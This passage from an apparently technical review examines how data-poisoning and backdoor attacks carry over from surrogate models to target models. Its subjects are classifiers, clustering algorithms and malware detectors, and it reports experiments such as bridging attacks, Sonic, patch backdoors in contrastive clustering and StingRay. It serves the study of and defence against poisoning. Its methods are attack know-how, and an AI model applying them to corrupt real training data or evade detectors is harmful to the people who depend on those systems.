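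The results on faces are much less reassuring. With 20% poison from the strongly regularised logistic surrogate, error rose from about 16% to 33% for the ordinary neural networks and from about 21% to 30% for the forests. The networks may have had too little clean data to offset the poison, since there were only 300 training images, but the experiments do not establish whether this was the cause. The networks resisted simple linear surrogates only on the digits, so this resistance should not be treated as a general property of neural networks.

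Random forests and neural networks were also tested only against poison made for other models. Gradient methods cannot attack a random forest directly, because its output changes in jumps rather than smoothly. For neural networks, efficient availability attacks were still an open problem in 2019. Nobody could therefore compare the surrogate attacks with a direct one, so a low error after poisoning could mean either that the target was robust or that the poison was unsuitable for it.

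### When the surrogate attack beats the direct one

According to the inequality above, a surrogate can at best equal the direct attack. In the digit experiments at 20% poison, however, the surrogate did better in 15 of the 64 pairings that have both results. Some of these differences are a single percentage point and could be chance, but others are large. For example, the direct attack on the strongly regularised linear SVM raised its error to only 9%, while poison from the strongly regularised logistic surrogate raised it to 26%.

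The inequality describes one short step on a straight slope, but the real attack takes many steps over a curved surface and can get stuck on a minor peak. Demontis and colleagues use this to explain the surprising cases. A smoother surrogate has fewer minor peaks, so the search can find poison that also harms the target and that a search on the target itself would have missed. This fits the results for the weakly regularised SVM, where poison made on strongly regularised surrogates did more harm than the direct attack. It explains the strongly regularised SVM less well, since that model should already be smooth.

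These cases also complicate the advice Demontis and colleagues give defenders, which is to use simpler, more strongly regularised models because direct attacks did less damage to them. For the linear SVM, the figures under direct attack are 34% with weak regularisation and 9% with strong regularisation. Under the worst poison from any source, they are 41% and 26%. Regularisation still helped, but much of its apparent benefit came from the direct attack working badly on the strongly regularised model.

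### How much does alignment explain?

If the theory is right, a surrogate attack should keep more of the direct attack's effect when the two models are more closely aligned. Demontis and colleagues checked this by correlating the alignment $R$ with the target's test error under the surrogate attack divided by its test error under the direct attack. The correlation was 0.91 for evasion on digits, but only 0.31 for poisoning, on both digits and faces. The poisoning correlation is statistically significant, but it accounts for only about a tenth of the variation, compared with more than four-fifths for evasion on digits.

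The measurement may explain part of the weakness. The theory concerns increases in loss, whereas the ratio uses total error, including mistakes the target makes without poison. At 10% poison, the strongly regularised linear SVM had an error of 7% under the direct attack and 4% with clean data, so a surrogate attack that had no effect would still get a ratio of 0.57 (4/7). This makes good surrogates harder to distinguish from useless ones, especially when the target resists poisoning.

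Another part probably lies in the theory, which predicts only the gain from moving a poison point. The starting loss $L$ already includes any harm the point does before the attacker moves it, for example because it has the wrong label. That harm can transfer even if the gradients point in unrelated directions. The theory also relies on a straight-line approximation, which is most accurate for small changes or for models with little curvature, so it is a poor fit for 125 points that each move a long way.

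The theory did better on a more direct check. The correlation between alignment and the similarity of the changes made by the surrogate and direct attacks was 0.65 on digits and 0.45 on faces. Well-aligned surrogates do tend to produce poison similar to that of the direct attack, but the theory is poor at predicting whether similar poison will do similar damage.

### The conditions the experiments assumed

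The attackers in these experiments knew the target's features, which for images were the pixels. If a malware detector uses different features from the surrogate, $g$ and $\hat g$ list different quantities, and the angle between them is meaningless until both are expressed as changes to the same file.

$V$ accounts for chance variation in the surrogate data when they come from the target's own distribution, as they did here, but the theory does not cover an attacker whose sample is a year out of date or comes from another country. The tasks had two classes and a few hundred training images. Demontis and colleagues expected their framework to extend to more classes and left that to future work.

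An attacker needs the target's gradient to compute $R$, and an attacker who has that gradient does not need a surrogate. Demontis and colleagues acknowledge that alignment cannot be measured directly in a black-box attack, and advise finding out how strongly the target is regularised instead. An attacker who cannot query the target may have no way to do this. The formula is more useful to a defender, who has the target and can quickly compute its alignment with surrogates that an attacker might plausibly build. Given the correlation of 0.31, the defender should not take much reassurance from a low value.

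### Newer theory from 2025 and 2026

The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) still lists transfer between models as a subject for future research. But recent work has extended the 2019 analysis in several directions and, in some cases, challenged its assumptions.

The gradient derivation above requires training to end at a minimum, which large deep networks seldom reach. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) avoids this requirement by differentiating through every step of training. Storing all the steps would take too much memory, so the method saves a few and replays the training in between to recover the others. The resulting gradients are exact, but for standard training routines they were often infinite and generally useless for optimisation.

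Engstrom and colleagues traced this to the shape of the loss. They changed the pixels of 1,000 training images slightly, then changed them again by the same amount, and checked whether each parameter of a small image network moved in the same direction both times. In standard training the directions agreed poorly. Agreement improved when they made the network wider, scaled down its final outputs and moved its normalisation layers, which lowered accuracy slightly. Following the gradient did more damage when the agreement was better. With these modifications, they cut a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, from 92% to 78% by corrupting a small fraction of the training data. The best earlier attack had lowered it only to 91%.

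The theory of Demontis and colleagues is seriously limited because $S$ and $R$ describe the slope at only one point. If the slope changes abruptly a short distance away, they give little information about the effect of a real step. An attacker who smooths the training routine to get a usable gradient is also, in effect, working on a surrogate, since the defender may train without the smoothing. Gradient-matching attacks avoid differentiating through the whole training run by comparing gradients during training.

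Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, call it "wishful" to assume that poison made on one fixed surrogate will carry over to other models. They studied recommender systems, where an attacker registers fake users to promote chosen items. In their opening example, an existing attack raised the promoted items' exposure by 32% on the surrogate, but by only 16–22% on three other models. Their attacker has the real users' data, so only the model is unknown.

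Their theory replaces the angle between two gradients with the distance between two sets of parameters. Let $\ell(w)$ be the attacker's loss, which is low when the attack succeeds, and suppose the target's parameters $w$ lie within a distance $r$ of the surrogate's parameters $\hat w$. Then

$$\ell(w)\;\le\;\ell(\hat w)+r\,\lVert\nabla\ell(\hat w)\rVert+\tfrac{1}{2}\beta r^2$$

where $\beta$ limits how quickly the gradient of $\ell$ can change. The attacker can compute the first two terms on the right without seeing the target. Poison is more likely to transfer if it works on the surrogate and would still work after a small shift in the surrogate's parameters. The attack therefore looks for the nearby shift that would hurt it most and optimises the poison against the shifted model. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) has a related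 result for evasion, which bounds the gap between surrogate and target by a sharpness penalty and a penalty for the difference between the models.

Xie and colleagues tested the method with fake users equal to 1% of the real ones. On a set of film ratings, they measured the share of users who saw at least one promoted item among their top 20 recommendations:

| Model trained on the data | No attack | Fixed surrogate | Shifted surrogate |
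|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF (the surrogate's own type) | 6.1% | 7.4% | 7.8% |
| BPR | 2.9% | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| LightGCN | 4.2% | 4.9% | 6.4% |

The improvement was largest on models the attacker had not used, as the theory predicts. It also appeared on models of the same type as the surrogate, so the shift may help the search find better poison in general as well as poison that transfers.

The assumption about distance is harder to accept. Xie and colleagues argue that different recommenders trained on the same data end up with similar parameters, because they all represent users and items as points in a shared space. But many of these models score an item by multiplying the user's coordinates by the item's and summing the products. Rotating the whole space can change the parameters a lot without changing any score. Two models that make identical recommendations may therefore have parameters that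 are far apart, and the bound would then guarantee very little unless one first rotated the models into alignment. The experiments are better evidence for the method than the bound is.

Work on regularisation has produced a more exact version of the argument about $S$. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, analysed backdoors in kernel ridge regression, a method that predicts from the similarity between a new input and the training examples and that serves as a mathematical model of very wide neural networks. Suppose the attacker adds $m$ nearly identical poison points with label $y_t$ to a training set of size $n$, and that these points dominate the prediction for an input carrying the trigger. The poison then changes that prediction by

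$$\Delta f=\frac{k_0\,y_t\,m}{n\lambda+k_\zeta m}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, $k_0$ is the similarity between the triggered input and the poison, and $k_\zeta$ is the similarity of a poison point to itself. If $k_0$, $k_\zeta$ and $y_t$ are 1 and $n\lambda$ is 10, ten poison points shift the prediction by 0.5 and ninety shift it by 0.9. Doubling the penalty reduces these shifts to 0.33 and 0.82, so stronger regularisation weakens the attack much more when there are few poison points.

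The 2019 digit experiments used a different attack but show a similar pattern for the logistic and ridge classifiers, though not for the linear SVM. With 5% poison, direct attacks raised the error of the weakly regularised logistic classifier to 24% and that of the strongly regularised one to 9%. With 20% poison, the errors were 31% and 28%. The ridge classifiers' errors were 15% and 12% with 5% poison, and equal with 20%.

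Granziol also proved that a different penalty, on how sharply the loss responds to changes in the input, weakens such poison but makes the model fit the training data less well. This penalty uses the ordinary input gradient, whereas $S$ for poisoning is defined by the gradient through training, and the proof involves no surrogate. In tests on 110-layer image networks, a stronger penalty made the backdoor less successful and always lowered accuracy on clean images.

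## Experiments on clustering

Most clustering algorithms put each item in exactly one group. Moving a poison point slightly does not change the clustering until an item switches groups, so an attacker has no gradient to follow. The attacker must either exploit how a particular algorithm forms groups or try many changes and keep those that work. Whether the poison transfers therefore depends heavily on the target algorithm.

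### How one point can join two groups

Single-linkage clustering starts with every item in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until the closest pair is farther apart than a chosen cutoff. It defines the distance between two groups as the distance between their closest members. Complete linkage uses the farthest members, and average linkage uses the mean distance over all pairs.

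Suppose six items have the values 0, 0.5, 1 and 5, 5.5, 6, and the algorithm merges groups that are less than 2.4 apart. The closest members of the two groups are 1 and 5, which are 4 apart, so the groups stay separate. An attacker now adds an item at 3:

| Linkage | Distance from the new item to each group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 2 | One group of seven |
| Average | 2.5 | The new item stays alone |
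| Complete | 3 | The new item stays alone |

Under complete linkage, no amount of poison could put 1 and 5 in the same group, because they would still be 4 apart. But poison could split a group by drawing some of its members away.

Any value between 2.6 and 3.4 is less than 2.4 from both 1 and 5, so the attacker does not have to hit 3 exactly, and a rough surrogate sample may be enough. An attacker who has never seen the six items could collect similar ones, find the gap between the two groups and aim for its middle. If the lower surrogate group ends at 0.9 and the upper one begins at 5.3, the attacker will choose 3.1, which works. If they end and begin at 1.2 and 6, the attacker will choose 3.6, which is too far from 1, and the poison joins only the upper group.

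The margin for error is twice the cutoff minus the gap, here $2 \times 2.4 - 4 = 0.8$. If the gap reaches 4.8, the margin disappears and the attacker needs a chain of two or more points. Errors also accumulate over features. In this example, a point can miss the middle of the gap sideways by at most $\sqrt{2.4^2-2^2}\approx 1.33$. In images of 784 pixels, an error of 0.05 in each pixel adds up to a distance of 1.4, which exceeds that limit. Real groups usually have more than one item near the gap, so there are more places where a point would connect them, but a surrogate sample still has to be much more accurate in each feature when there are many features.

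### The bridging attack

Biggio and colleagues used this weakness in their 2013 attack on single linkage. When the algorithm leaves $k$ groups, its record of merges contains $k-1$ links longer than the cutoff for joining groups. The attack tests the midpoint of each of these links, adds the most harmful one as a bridge, and repeats the process on the new clustering. This takes much less computation than searching all possible points.

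The algorithm in these experiments could choose a new number of groups after each bridge, so it could separate two bridged groups by lowering the cutoff. This would also break up any group with a wide gap inside it. In the six-item example, a cutoff just below 2 would undo the bridge without breaking up any group. If one of the groups had contained a gap of 2.2, the same cutoff would have broken that group in two.

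Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on three datasets, using five random samples of each. The first was artificial and had 80 two-dimensional points in four groups. The second had 475 malware samples described by six measurements of their web traffic, such as the average length of the addresses they requested. The third had 990 images of the digits 0, 1 and 6.

In the table below, "split" is the number of final groups that contain items from the most fragmented original group, and "merge" is the largest number of original groups that have items in the same final group. Both are 1 if the attack has no effect.

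| Poison | Artificial data, 20% poison (split / merge) | Malware, 5% (split / merge) | Digits, 1% (split / merge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random points | 1.15 / 1.29 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Best of several random points | 1.40 / 1.54 | 1.00 / 1.34 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Bridges, chosen by measured effect | 2.40 / 1.40 | 1.49 / 1.31 | 33.9 / 1.02 |
| Bridges, chosen by estimated effect | 3.85 / 1.22 | 2.76 / 1.12 | 33.9 / 1.02 |

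The bridges mainly split groups. On the digits, poison amounting to 0.2% of the data, or about two images, raised the number of groups to 100, the most the experiment allowed. This made the grouping useless by scattering each digit over dozens of groups, but almost every group still held only one kind of digit, so the attack did not confuse 0s with 6s.

An attacker who knows only the range of each feature can still add random points. These did some damage in two dimensions and none on the digits, where a random image is far from every real one and ends up in its own cluster. The bridges on the digits looked like blends of the two digits they were meant to connect. Knowing the data clearly matters in this attack, but the experiments compare only complete knowledge with almost none, and an attacker with a surrogate sample would know something in between.

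Moving images too far can also spoil an attack. In a targeted attack, Biggio and colleagues altered 100 images of the digit 3 so that the algorithm would group them with the 6s. This worked when they moved each image by a distance of about 3 to 4. When they moved the images further, some of the 3s separated from the 6s again, because the altered images no longer bridged the two groups.

The exact midpoint is also impossible in some systems. When Biggio and colleagues adapted the attack to Malheur in 2014, each feature recorded only whether a program showed a certain behaviour, so it could not take a value halfway between yes and no.

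Single linkage was a natural first target because several security tools used it, but its clusters are unusually easy to bridge. Biggio and colleagues expected algorithms based on averages to resist poisoning better than single linkage, and they warned against generalising from their results.

### A surrogate network

In *Practical Attacks Against Graph-based Clustering*, Chen, Monrose and colleagues (2017) ran an early test of surrogate data in clustering. They attacked a reimplementation of Pleiades, a system for detecting malware that finds its controller by looking up large numbers of generated domain names, most of which do not exist. Pleiades groups nonexistent domains that the same machines have looked up, and a classifier then tries to recognise the malware family behind each group. The attacker always knew the features, the algorithms and their settings, but had one of three levels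 of knowledge about the data.

The best-informed attacker had the defender's data, which came from a telecommunications company and covered about 262,000 machines a day. The moderately informed attacker had a surrogate dataset from a university network with 8,782 machines. Of the 210,000 nonexistent domains in the university data, only 227 also appeared in the company's. The least-informed attacker knew only the machines they had infected and some public information.

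In one attack, the infected machines also looked up unrelated nonexistent domains, so that the algorithm grouped these with the malware's own domains. The attack required so little knowledge that the surrogate was hardly necessary. Even the least-informed attacker made 84% of the groups too noisy to be useful.

In a second attack, the attacker spread the malware's lookups so thinly over the infected machines that the algorithm no longer grouped them together. Without a surrogate network to test on, an attacker has to guess how thinly to spread them. Chen and colleagues found that guessing could still succeed, since 75% of the possible configurations escaped detection. Simple changes to the defender's settings reduced the figures for the two attacks to 0.2% and 25%.

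Chen and colleagues call their work evasion because the attacker wants to hide and does not change the classifier's training data. Under the definition used here, it is also poisoning, since the attacker tampers with the data to be clustered. Their work suggests that a surrogate dataset from a very different network can be good enough when the attack relies on a general weakness of the algorithm.

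### Attacking an algorithm the attacker cannot name

Later attacks dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the algorithm. In *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms*, Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra (2019) altered a single existing item so that other items changed groups. They started with the item closest to the centre of the neighbouring group, and limited the changes so that the item would not look like an outlier.

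In k-means, which assigns each item to the group with the nearest mean, changing one item can move another to a different group. For example, two groups might be {0, 20, 40, 40} and {55, 61}, with means of 25 and 58. If the attacker changes one of the 40s to 58, that item joins the second group, whose mean stays at 58, and the mean of the first group falls to 20. The other 40 is now 20 from the first mean and 18 from the second, so it also switches groups, although the attacker did not change it.

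The attack did the most harm to Ward's method, which at each step merges the two groups whose union adds least to the spread within groups. Altering one small image of a 4 moved 24 images, including the altered one, out of a group of 181. On larger images of the digits 2 and 3, only two images switched groups. With K-means, a total of two wheat kernels switched in a group of 79, and five hand postures in a group of 209.

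Chhabra and colleagues call their attack black-box, but the attacker has the whole dataset and an approximate version of the distance measure the target uses. The attacker does not need to know which algorithm the target uses, but must be able to run it, because the search runs it on every candidate change.

They also argue that poison made with the approximate distance measure will work under the true one. An item switches clusters if its distance to the second centre minus its distance to the first is negative. The proof shows only that this difference is greater than a certain negative number, so it could still be positive. The proof therefore shows that transfer is possible, but does not guarantee it.

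*A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering* (Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo, 2020) extended the approach to many items at once with a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on evolution. Each candidate is a set of changes to the data. The search picks an earlier candidate, favouring those that did more damage with fewer and smaller changes, mixes it with the latest one, and makes some random alterations. It also removes some changes to keep the poison inconspicuous. For speed, it moves items only in the general direction of the group they are meant to join.

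On images of the digits 2 and 3, this method moved 12 images to a different cluster by altering one image. The earlier attack moved only two, even though it could change each pixel twice as much. It also produced some impossible images, with pixels brighter than white. On the digits 1 and 4, the earlier attack moved 11 images, but 9 after these pixels were corrected.

The genetic search scores each candidate by querying the target. Cinà and colleagues used 110 queries in their main experiments, which is few for such a method, but each query requires the target to cluster the entire altered dataset and reveal the result. This is easy when the target is a service that anyone can run on their own data. If the target is a company that clusters its malware once a week, 110 queries would take about two years, and the company would have to publish the groups each time.

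### Measuring the damage

To compare clusterings before and after an attack, Cinà and colleagues used adjusted mutual information, or AMI. For two groupings of the same items, it is

$$\mathrm{AMI}=\frac{I-I_0}{H_{\max}-I_0}$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing an item's group in one clustering helps to predict its group in the other. $I_0$ is the mutual information expected by chance, given the group sizes. The entropy of a clustering measures how uncertain a randomly chosen item's group is. $H_{\max}$ is the larger of the two clusterings' entropies, and the mutual information cannot exceed it. AMI is 1 if the clusterings are identical and 0 if they agree no better than chance.

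With only two groups, AMI can fall very quickly. If one of the six items in the earlier example switches groups, the score drops from 1 to 0.34. If a bridge merges the two groups, the score drops to 0, because the new grouping no longer gives any information about which group an item was in before. A score near zero may therefore result from a single successful bridge.

### A test with surrogate data

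Cinà and colleagues also ran the kind of experiment the 2013 paper had left to future work. They drew two random samples of 1,600 images of shirts and ankle boots from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing photographs. They made the poison using the first sample and tested it on the second. The clustering got worse as the attack grew stronger, so the attacker did not need the target's own images.

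This is direct evidence that surrogate data can work in clustering, but the conditions were favourable. The surrogate and target samples came from the same collection, were the same size and contained the same two classes in equal numbers. Cinà and colleagues did not discuss how much less damage the attack did because it used the surrogate sample, or how small or unrepresentative that sample could be before the attack failed.

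Cinà and colleagues also took images altered to mislead K-means and tested them on classifiers trained on 60,000 clean Fashion-MNIST images. All the classifiers, which included support vector machines, random forests and a neural network, were less accurate on the altered images. They present this as transfer from clustering to supervised learning, but in this report's terms it is transfer of an evasion attack, since the classifiers never trained on the altered images. The result is not very surprising, because the search pushes boots towards the average shirt, and a boot that looks more like a shirt should be harder for any classifier to label.

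### Sonic: a surrogate chosen for speed

Running the target algorithm for every candidate becomes slow on large datasets. Villani, Lazzaro and colleagues (2024), in *Sonic*, kept the genetic search but replaced the target with a faster surrogate. Their main target was HDBSCAN\*, which groups densely packed items and labels isolated ones as noise. HDBSCAN\* has to recluster the whole dataset whenever the data change. The surrogate, FISHDBC, approximates its results but can add new items to an existing clustering, so the attack clusters the untouched data once and then adds only the altered items for each candidate.

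On 4,000 MNIST handwritten digits, with 1% of them altered, Sonic was on average 27 times faster than the same search run directly on HDBSCAN\* and did about as much damage. The attacker here has all the data and knows the target algorithm, so the surrogate saves time but does not replace missing knowledge.

Villani and colleagues then tested the poison on algorithms other than the one the surrogate imitated. They set FISHDBC to imitate HDBSCAN\*, single linkage or DBSCAN, an older density-based method. The low budget let the attacker alter 1% of the digits and change each feature by at most 0.2. The high budget raised these limits to 10% and 0.5. The table gives the AMI between the clean and poisoned clusterings, so lower scores mean more damage. The scores for the direct attack are calculated from the differences that Villani and colleagues report, so rounding may put them off by 0.01.

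| Target (digits) | Low: HDBSCAN\* surrogate | Low: single-linkage surrogate | Low: direct attack | High: HDBSCAN\* surrogate | High: single-linkage surrogate | High: direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDBSCAN\* | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| DBSCAN | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Single linkage | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Complete linkage | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
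| Average linkage | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Ward | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.65 |

The second dataset contained about 2,300 posts from four internet discussion groups. The attack targeted the posts on baseball and Christianity. The low budget for this dataset let the attacker alter 5% of the items.

| Target (posts) | Low: HDBSCAN\* surrogate | Low: single-linkage surrogate | Low: direct attack | High: HDBSCAN\* surrogate | High: single-linkage surrogate | High: direct attack |
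|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDBSCAN\* | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| DBSCAN | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Single linkage | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Complete linkage | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Average linkage | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| Ward | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.58 |

The surrogate that imitated DBSCAN gave results close to those of the single-linkage surrogate on both datasets.

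### Transfer, or a target that almost anything breaks?

On the digits, single linkage nearly collapsed whichever surrogate the attacker used. Its score was 0.04 under both budgets, although the high budget let the attacker alter ten times as many items. Because the target was already broken, these scores can't be used to compare poisons, so they are weak evidence that the attack transfers well.

Other results in the tables suggest that single linkage breaks very easily. On the posts, poison from the single-linkage surrogate barely affected HDBSCAN\*, which kept a score of 0.96, but it reduced single linkage to 0.21, about as low as the stronger poison did. The search method probably explains why this poison is weak. If nearly every candidate wrecks the surrogate, they all receive similar damage scores, so the penalty for altering many features favours the smallest changes, which work only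 on fragile targets.

The 2013 experiments seem to contradict this, since random points had no effect on single-linkage clustering of the digits. However, the algorithm in those experiments could choose a new cutoff to limit the damage. Sonic's changes are also far from random. The search moves altered items towards nearby items in the groups under attack, which encourages the groups to merge. This tendency is present with every surrogate and may cause most of the damage. Altering the same number of items by the same amounts in random directions would help to separate the explanations, but the transfer tables include no such comparison.

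The more robust targets are a better test of transfer. Poison from the surrogates hardly affected complete, average and Ward linkage on the digits at the low budget, but the direct attack failed there too, so there was little damage to transfer. At the high budget, the direct attack lowered the score for complete linkage by 0.37. Poison from the HDBSCAN\* surrogate kept most of that effect, lowering the score by 0.31, but poison from the single-linkage surrogate lowered it by only 0.06, so the choice of surrogate made a large difference here.

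On the posts, the same surrogate did nearly as well as the direct attack against average linkage at the high budget, and outperformed it against complete linkage. But it largely failed against Ward, which it lowered only to 0.93, while the direct attack lowered it to 0.58. A surrogate can therefore work well against one algorithm but poorly against another on the same data.

The HDBSCAN\* surrogate was the best source, or tied for best, for every target in both tables. For small classifiers, a surrogate about as complex as the target was a reasonable first guess. The clustering results instead suggest avoiding surrogates that are too easy to disrupt, because they give the search little information. This conclusion is tentative, since the experiments covered only two datasets and three closely related surrogates.

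All of these tests gave the attacker the target's actual data, so only the algorithm was unknown. Cinà and colleagues' test with two samples varied only the data. Someone attacking a private malware collection would often have to guess both, and the errors could add up.

### Clustering with neural networks

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 deal with poisoning attacks on clustering. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. Contrastive clustering makes two altered versions of each unlabelled image, for example by cropping it or shifting its colours, and trains a neural network to represent both versions alike and put them in the same group.

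The attacker adds a small coloured patch to some of the training images. If the patch is still visible after the cropping and colour changes, it appears in both altered versions of the image, and the network learns to treat it as a useful feature. The model then tends to group images with the same patch together. After training, the attacker can add the patch to a new image to make the model put it in the wrong group, while images without the patch are grouped normally. The patch had almost no effect on a model trained on clean data, lowering its accuracy on one dataset from 89.5% to 89.0%, so the damage depends on the poisoned training.

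Zhou and colleagues allow for an attacker who trains a surrogate model, but the patches in their experiments are enlarged random 4×4 images and need no optimisation against any model. The attack relies on a property that contrastive methods share, much as bridging relies on the distance rule of single linkage. The attacker does need some knowledge of the data. In the tests where every class had its own patch, Zhou and colleagues used the true classes to assign patches to images, and an attacker with unlabelled images would first have to work out those classes.

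## Experiments on small classifiers with one kind of knowledge withheld

Researchers can measure how much a piece of knowledge helps an attacker by running the same attack with and without it. Four studies published between 2015 and 2020 made such comparisons for classifiers. Depending on what the attacker lacked, the poison lost between almost none and nearly all of its effect.

### Without the training data

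In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) made poison from surrogate data and used it on a classifier, an experiment that the earlier papers had postponed. They targeted three methods that determine which features matter while fitting a linear function. LASSO uses a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero, which removes the corresponding features from the model. Ridge regression shrinks the weights without removing features, and the elastic net mixes the two penalties.

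The task was to recognise malicious PDF files from how often each of 114 keywords appeared in them. Each target trained on 300 files. The attacker with perfect knowledge had the same 300, while the other attacker had a separate sample of 300 from the same collection of about 12,000. Both knew the keywords and the algorithm. Xiao and colleagues added up to 75 poison points, or 20% of the training data, and averaged the error on 5,000 test files over five repetitions.

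LASSO's error rose from 2% to about 20%, and the errors of the other two methods rose slightly less. Xiao and colleagues plotted the results for both attackers and reported "no substantial differences", but did not quantify the gap. With five repetitions, a difference of one or two percentage points would have been hard to detect. Mislabelled copies of training files did much less harm than the optimised points, so the large amount of poison does not explain the result by itself.

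The gap was probably small because both attackers wanted to cause errors on files that neither had seen. Each had to estimate the damage from 300 files, and the better-informed attacker's only advantage was knowing which files the target would learn from. That knowledge helps little if different samples of 300 files from the collection produce much the same linear model. The gap might have been far larger for an attacker whose files were older or came from another source, but the experiment did not include one.

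Xiao and colleagues also measured how much the poison changed the choice of features. Suppose a method picks $k$ of $d$ features before the attack and $k$ after it, and $r$ features appear in both sets. Their stability index is

$$I=\frac{rd-k^2}{k(d-k)}$$

Two identical sets score 1. Two random sets of 30 keywords out of 114 share about eight on average, which gives a score near 0. With less than 5% poison, LASSO's choice was already almost random by this measure. Xiao and colleagues concluded that the attacker can "almost arbitrarily control feature selection", which overstates the result. A score near 0 shows that the attacker can make the selection almost random. Making LASSO pick particular features would take a targeted attack, which they did not try.

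### Without the algorithm

Muñoz-González and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the training data and the features but not the learning algorithm. They used logistic regression, an early linear classifier called Adaline, and a multilayer perceptron, a neural network with one hidden layer of ten units in this case. Each served in turn as the surrogate, with the other two as targets.

To include the neural network, Muñoz-González and colleagues ran a fixed number of training steps (200 for the network) instead of training to an exact minimum. They then retraced the steps in reverse, without having stored them, to calculate how the poison had affected the result.

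One dataset held 4,601 emails, each described by which of 54 words it contained. The other held 530 samples of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, and 549 harmless programs. Each target trained on 100 examples, to which the attacker added up to 20 mislabelled and optimised ones. Direct attacks raised the linear classifiers' error on spam to as much as 30%, and the network's to as much as 25%. On ransomware, the network was about as vulnerable as the others.

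Muñoz-González and colleagues plotted the transfer results, which had a clear pattern:

| Poison made against | Effect on a linear target | Effect on the neural network |
|---|---|---|
| A linear classifier | About the same as on the surrogate's own type | Smaller, but still noticeable |
| The neural network | Much smaller | (direct attack) |

The poison crafted against the network harmed the network but transferred weakly to the linear classifiers, so a failed search does not explain the weak transfer. A network can bend its boundary around a few unusual points, and poison that relies on such a bend may barely move a straight boundary. Muñoz-González and colleagues did not test this explanation.

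A smaller experiment used images of the digits 1, 5 and 6, with logistic regression and a convolutional network of more than 450,000 parameters. Each attack added only ten poison points to 1,000 training images. The direct attack on logistic regression raised its error from 2% to 4.3%, but the same poison had no effect on the convolutional network. The direct attack on the convolutional network barely raised its error either, so this is a poor test of transfer. Poison made against the convolutional network did no more harm to logistic regression than random wrong labels, because the poisoned images looked almost identical to the originals and so were little more than ordinary digits with wrong labels.

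### The FAIL model

Neither study hid any features from the attacker, although features are what security companies most often keep secret. Suciu and colleagues proposed the FAIL model, which describes an attacker along four dimensions: features, algorithm, instances and leverage. The first three are the familiar kinds of knowledge. "Algorithm" includes the trained parameters, and "instances" are the labelled training examples. Leverage is the set of features that the attacker can change.

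Leverage is what an attacker can change, which can differ from what the attacker knows. Among the systems that Suciu and colleagues attacked is one that uses Twitter posts and public vulnerability databases to predict which software vulnerabilities criminals will exploit. An attacker can read both sources but can influence only the posts. Conversely, an attacker who adds code to a program makes the file larger, even without knowing that the detector measures file size.

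### StingRay, a targeted attack

Suciu and colleagues tested the model with a targeted attack called StingRay, which does not require the attacker to choose the poison's labels. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) describe it as a loop in their *Technical Report*. Suppose the attacker wants a detector to accept one malicious app. The attacker takes a harmless app that resembles it, copies in a few of the malicious app's features, and adds the result to the surrogate's training data. The attacker repeats this until the surrogate accepts the malicious app or the budget runs out. The full attack also discards any poison that would noticeably harm the surrogate's other predictions, but Suciu and colleagues left this step out when they compared levels of knowledge.

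The attack depends on other people labelling the poison as harmless. To test whether they would, Suciu and colleagues built modified apps and submitted them to VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus products. Of the 11,847 modified apps whose originals VirusTotal still considered harmless, 10,536 (89%) were also labelled harmless.

The experiments compared levels of knowledge on two targets. The first was a copy of Drebin, an Android malware detector that uses a linear SVM with 545,333 yes-or-no features, such as whether an app asks to read the user's contacts. The attacker could add up to 425 poison apps, about 0.5% of the training set. The second was a convolutional network that classified the small photographs in CIFAR-10 with 78% accuracy. For images, the StingRay attack changes a photograph so that the network's internal representation of it moves closer to that of the target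 image.

### Perceived and actual success

An attacker who cannot see the target has to use the surrogate to decide whether an attack is worth launching. Suciu and colleagues therefore reported three success rates. Perceived success is the share of attacks that work on the surrogate. Actual success is the share that work on the target when the attacker launches only those that worked on the surrogate. Potential success is the share that would work on the target if the attacker launched all of them.

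These are the rates for the malware detector, in per cent, over 1,717 attacks:

| What the attacker had | Perceived | Actual | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 60% of the features | 77 | 12 | 13 |
| 20% of the features | 79 | 3 | 5 |
| A linear model trained by a different method | 42 | 33 | 42 |
| An SVM with the wrong settings | 38 | 35 | 48 |
| 10% of the training apps | 69 | 27 | 27 |
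| 8,514 other apps from the same distribution | 53 | 21 | 24 |
| 43,865 other apps from the same distribution | 36 | 29 | 39 |
| Full knowledge, but only about 40% of features changeable | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| The same limit, and a tenth as many apps | 49 | 16 | 17 |
| The same limit, and a hundredth as many apps | 73 | 12 | 13 |

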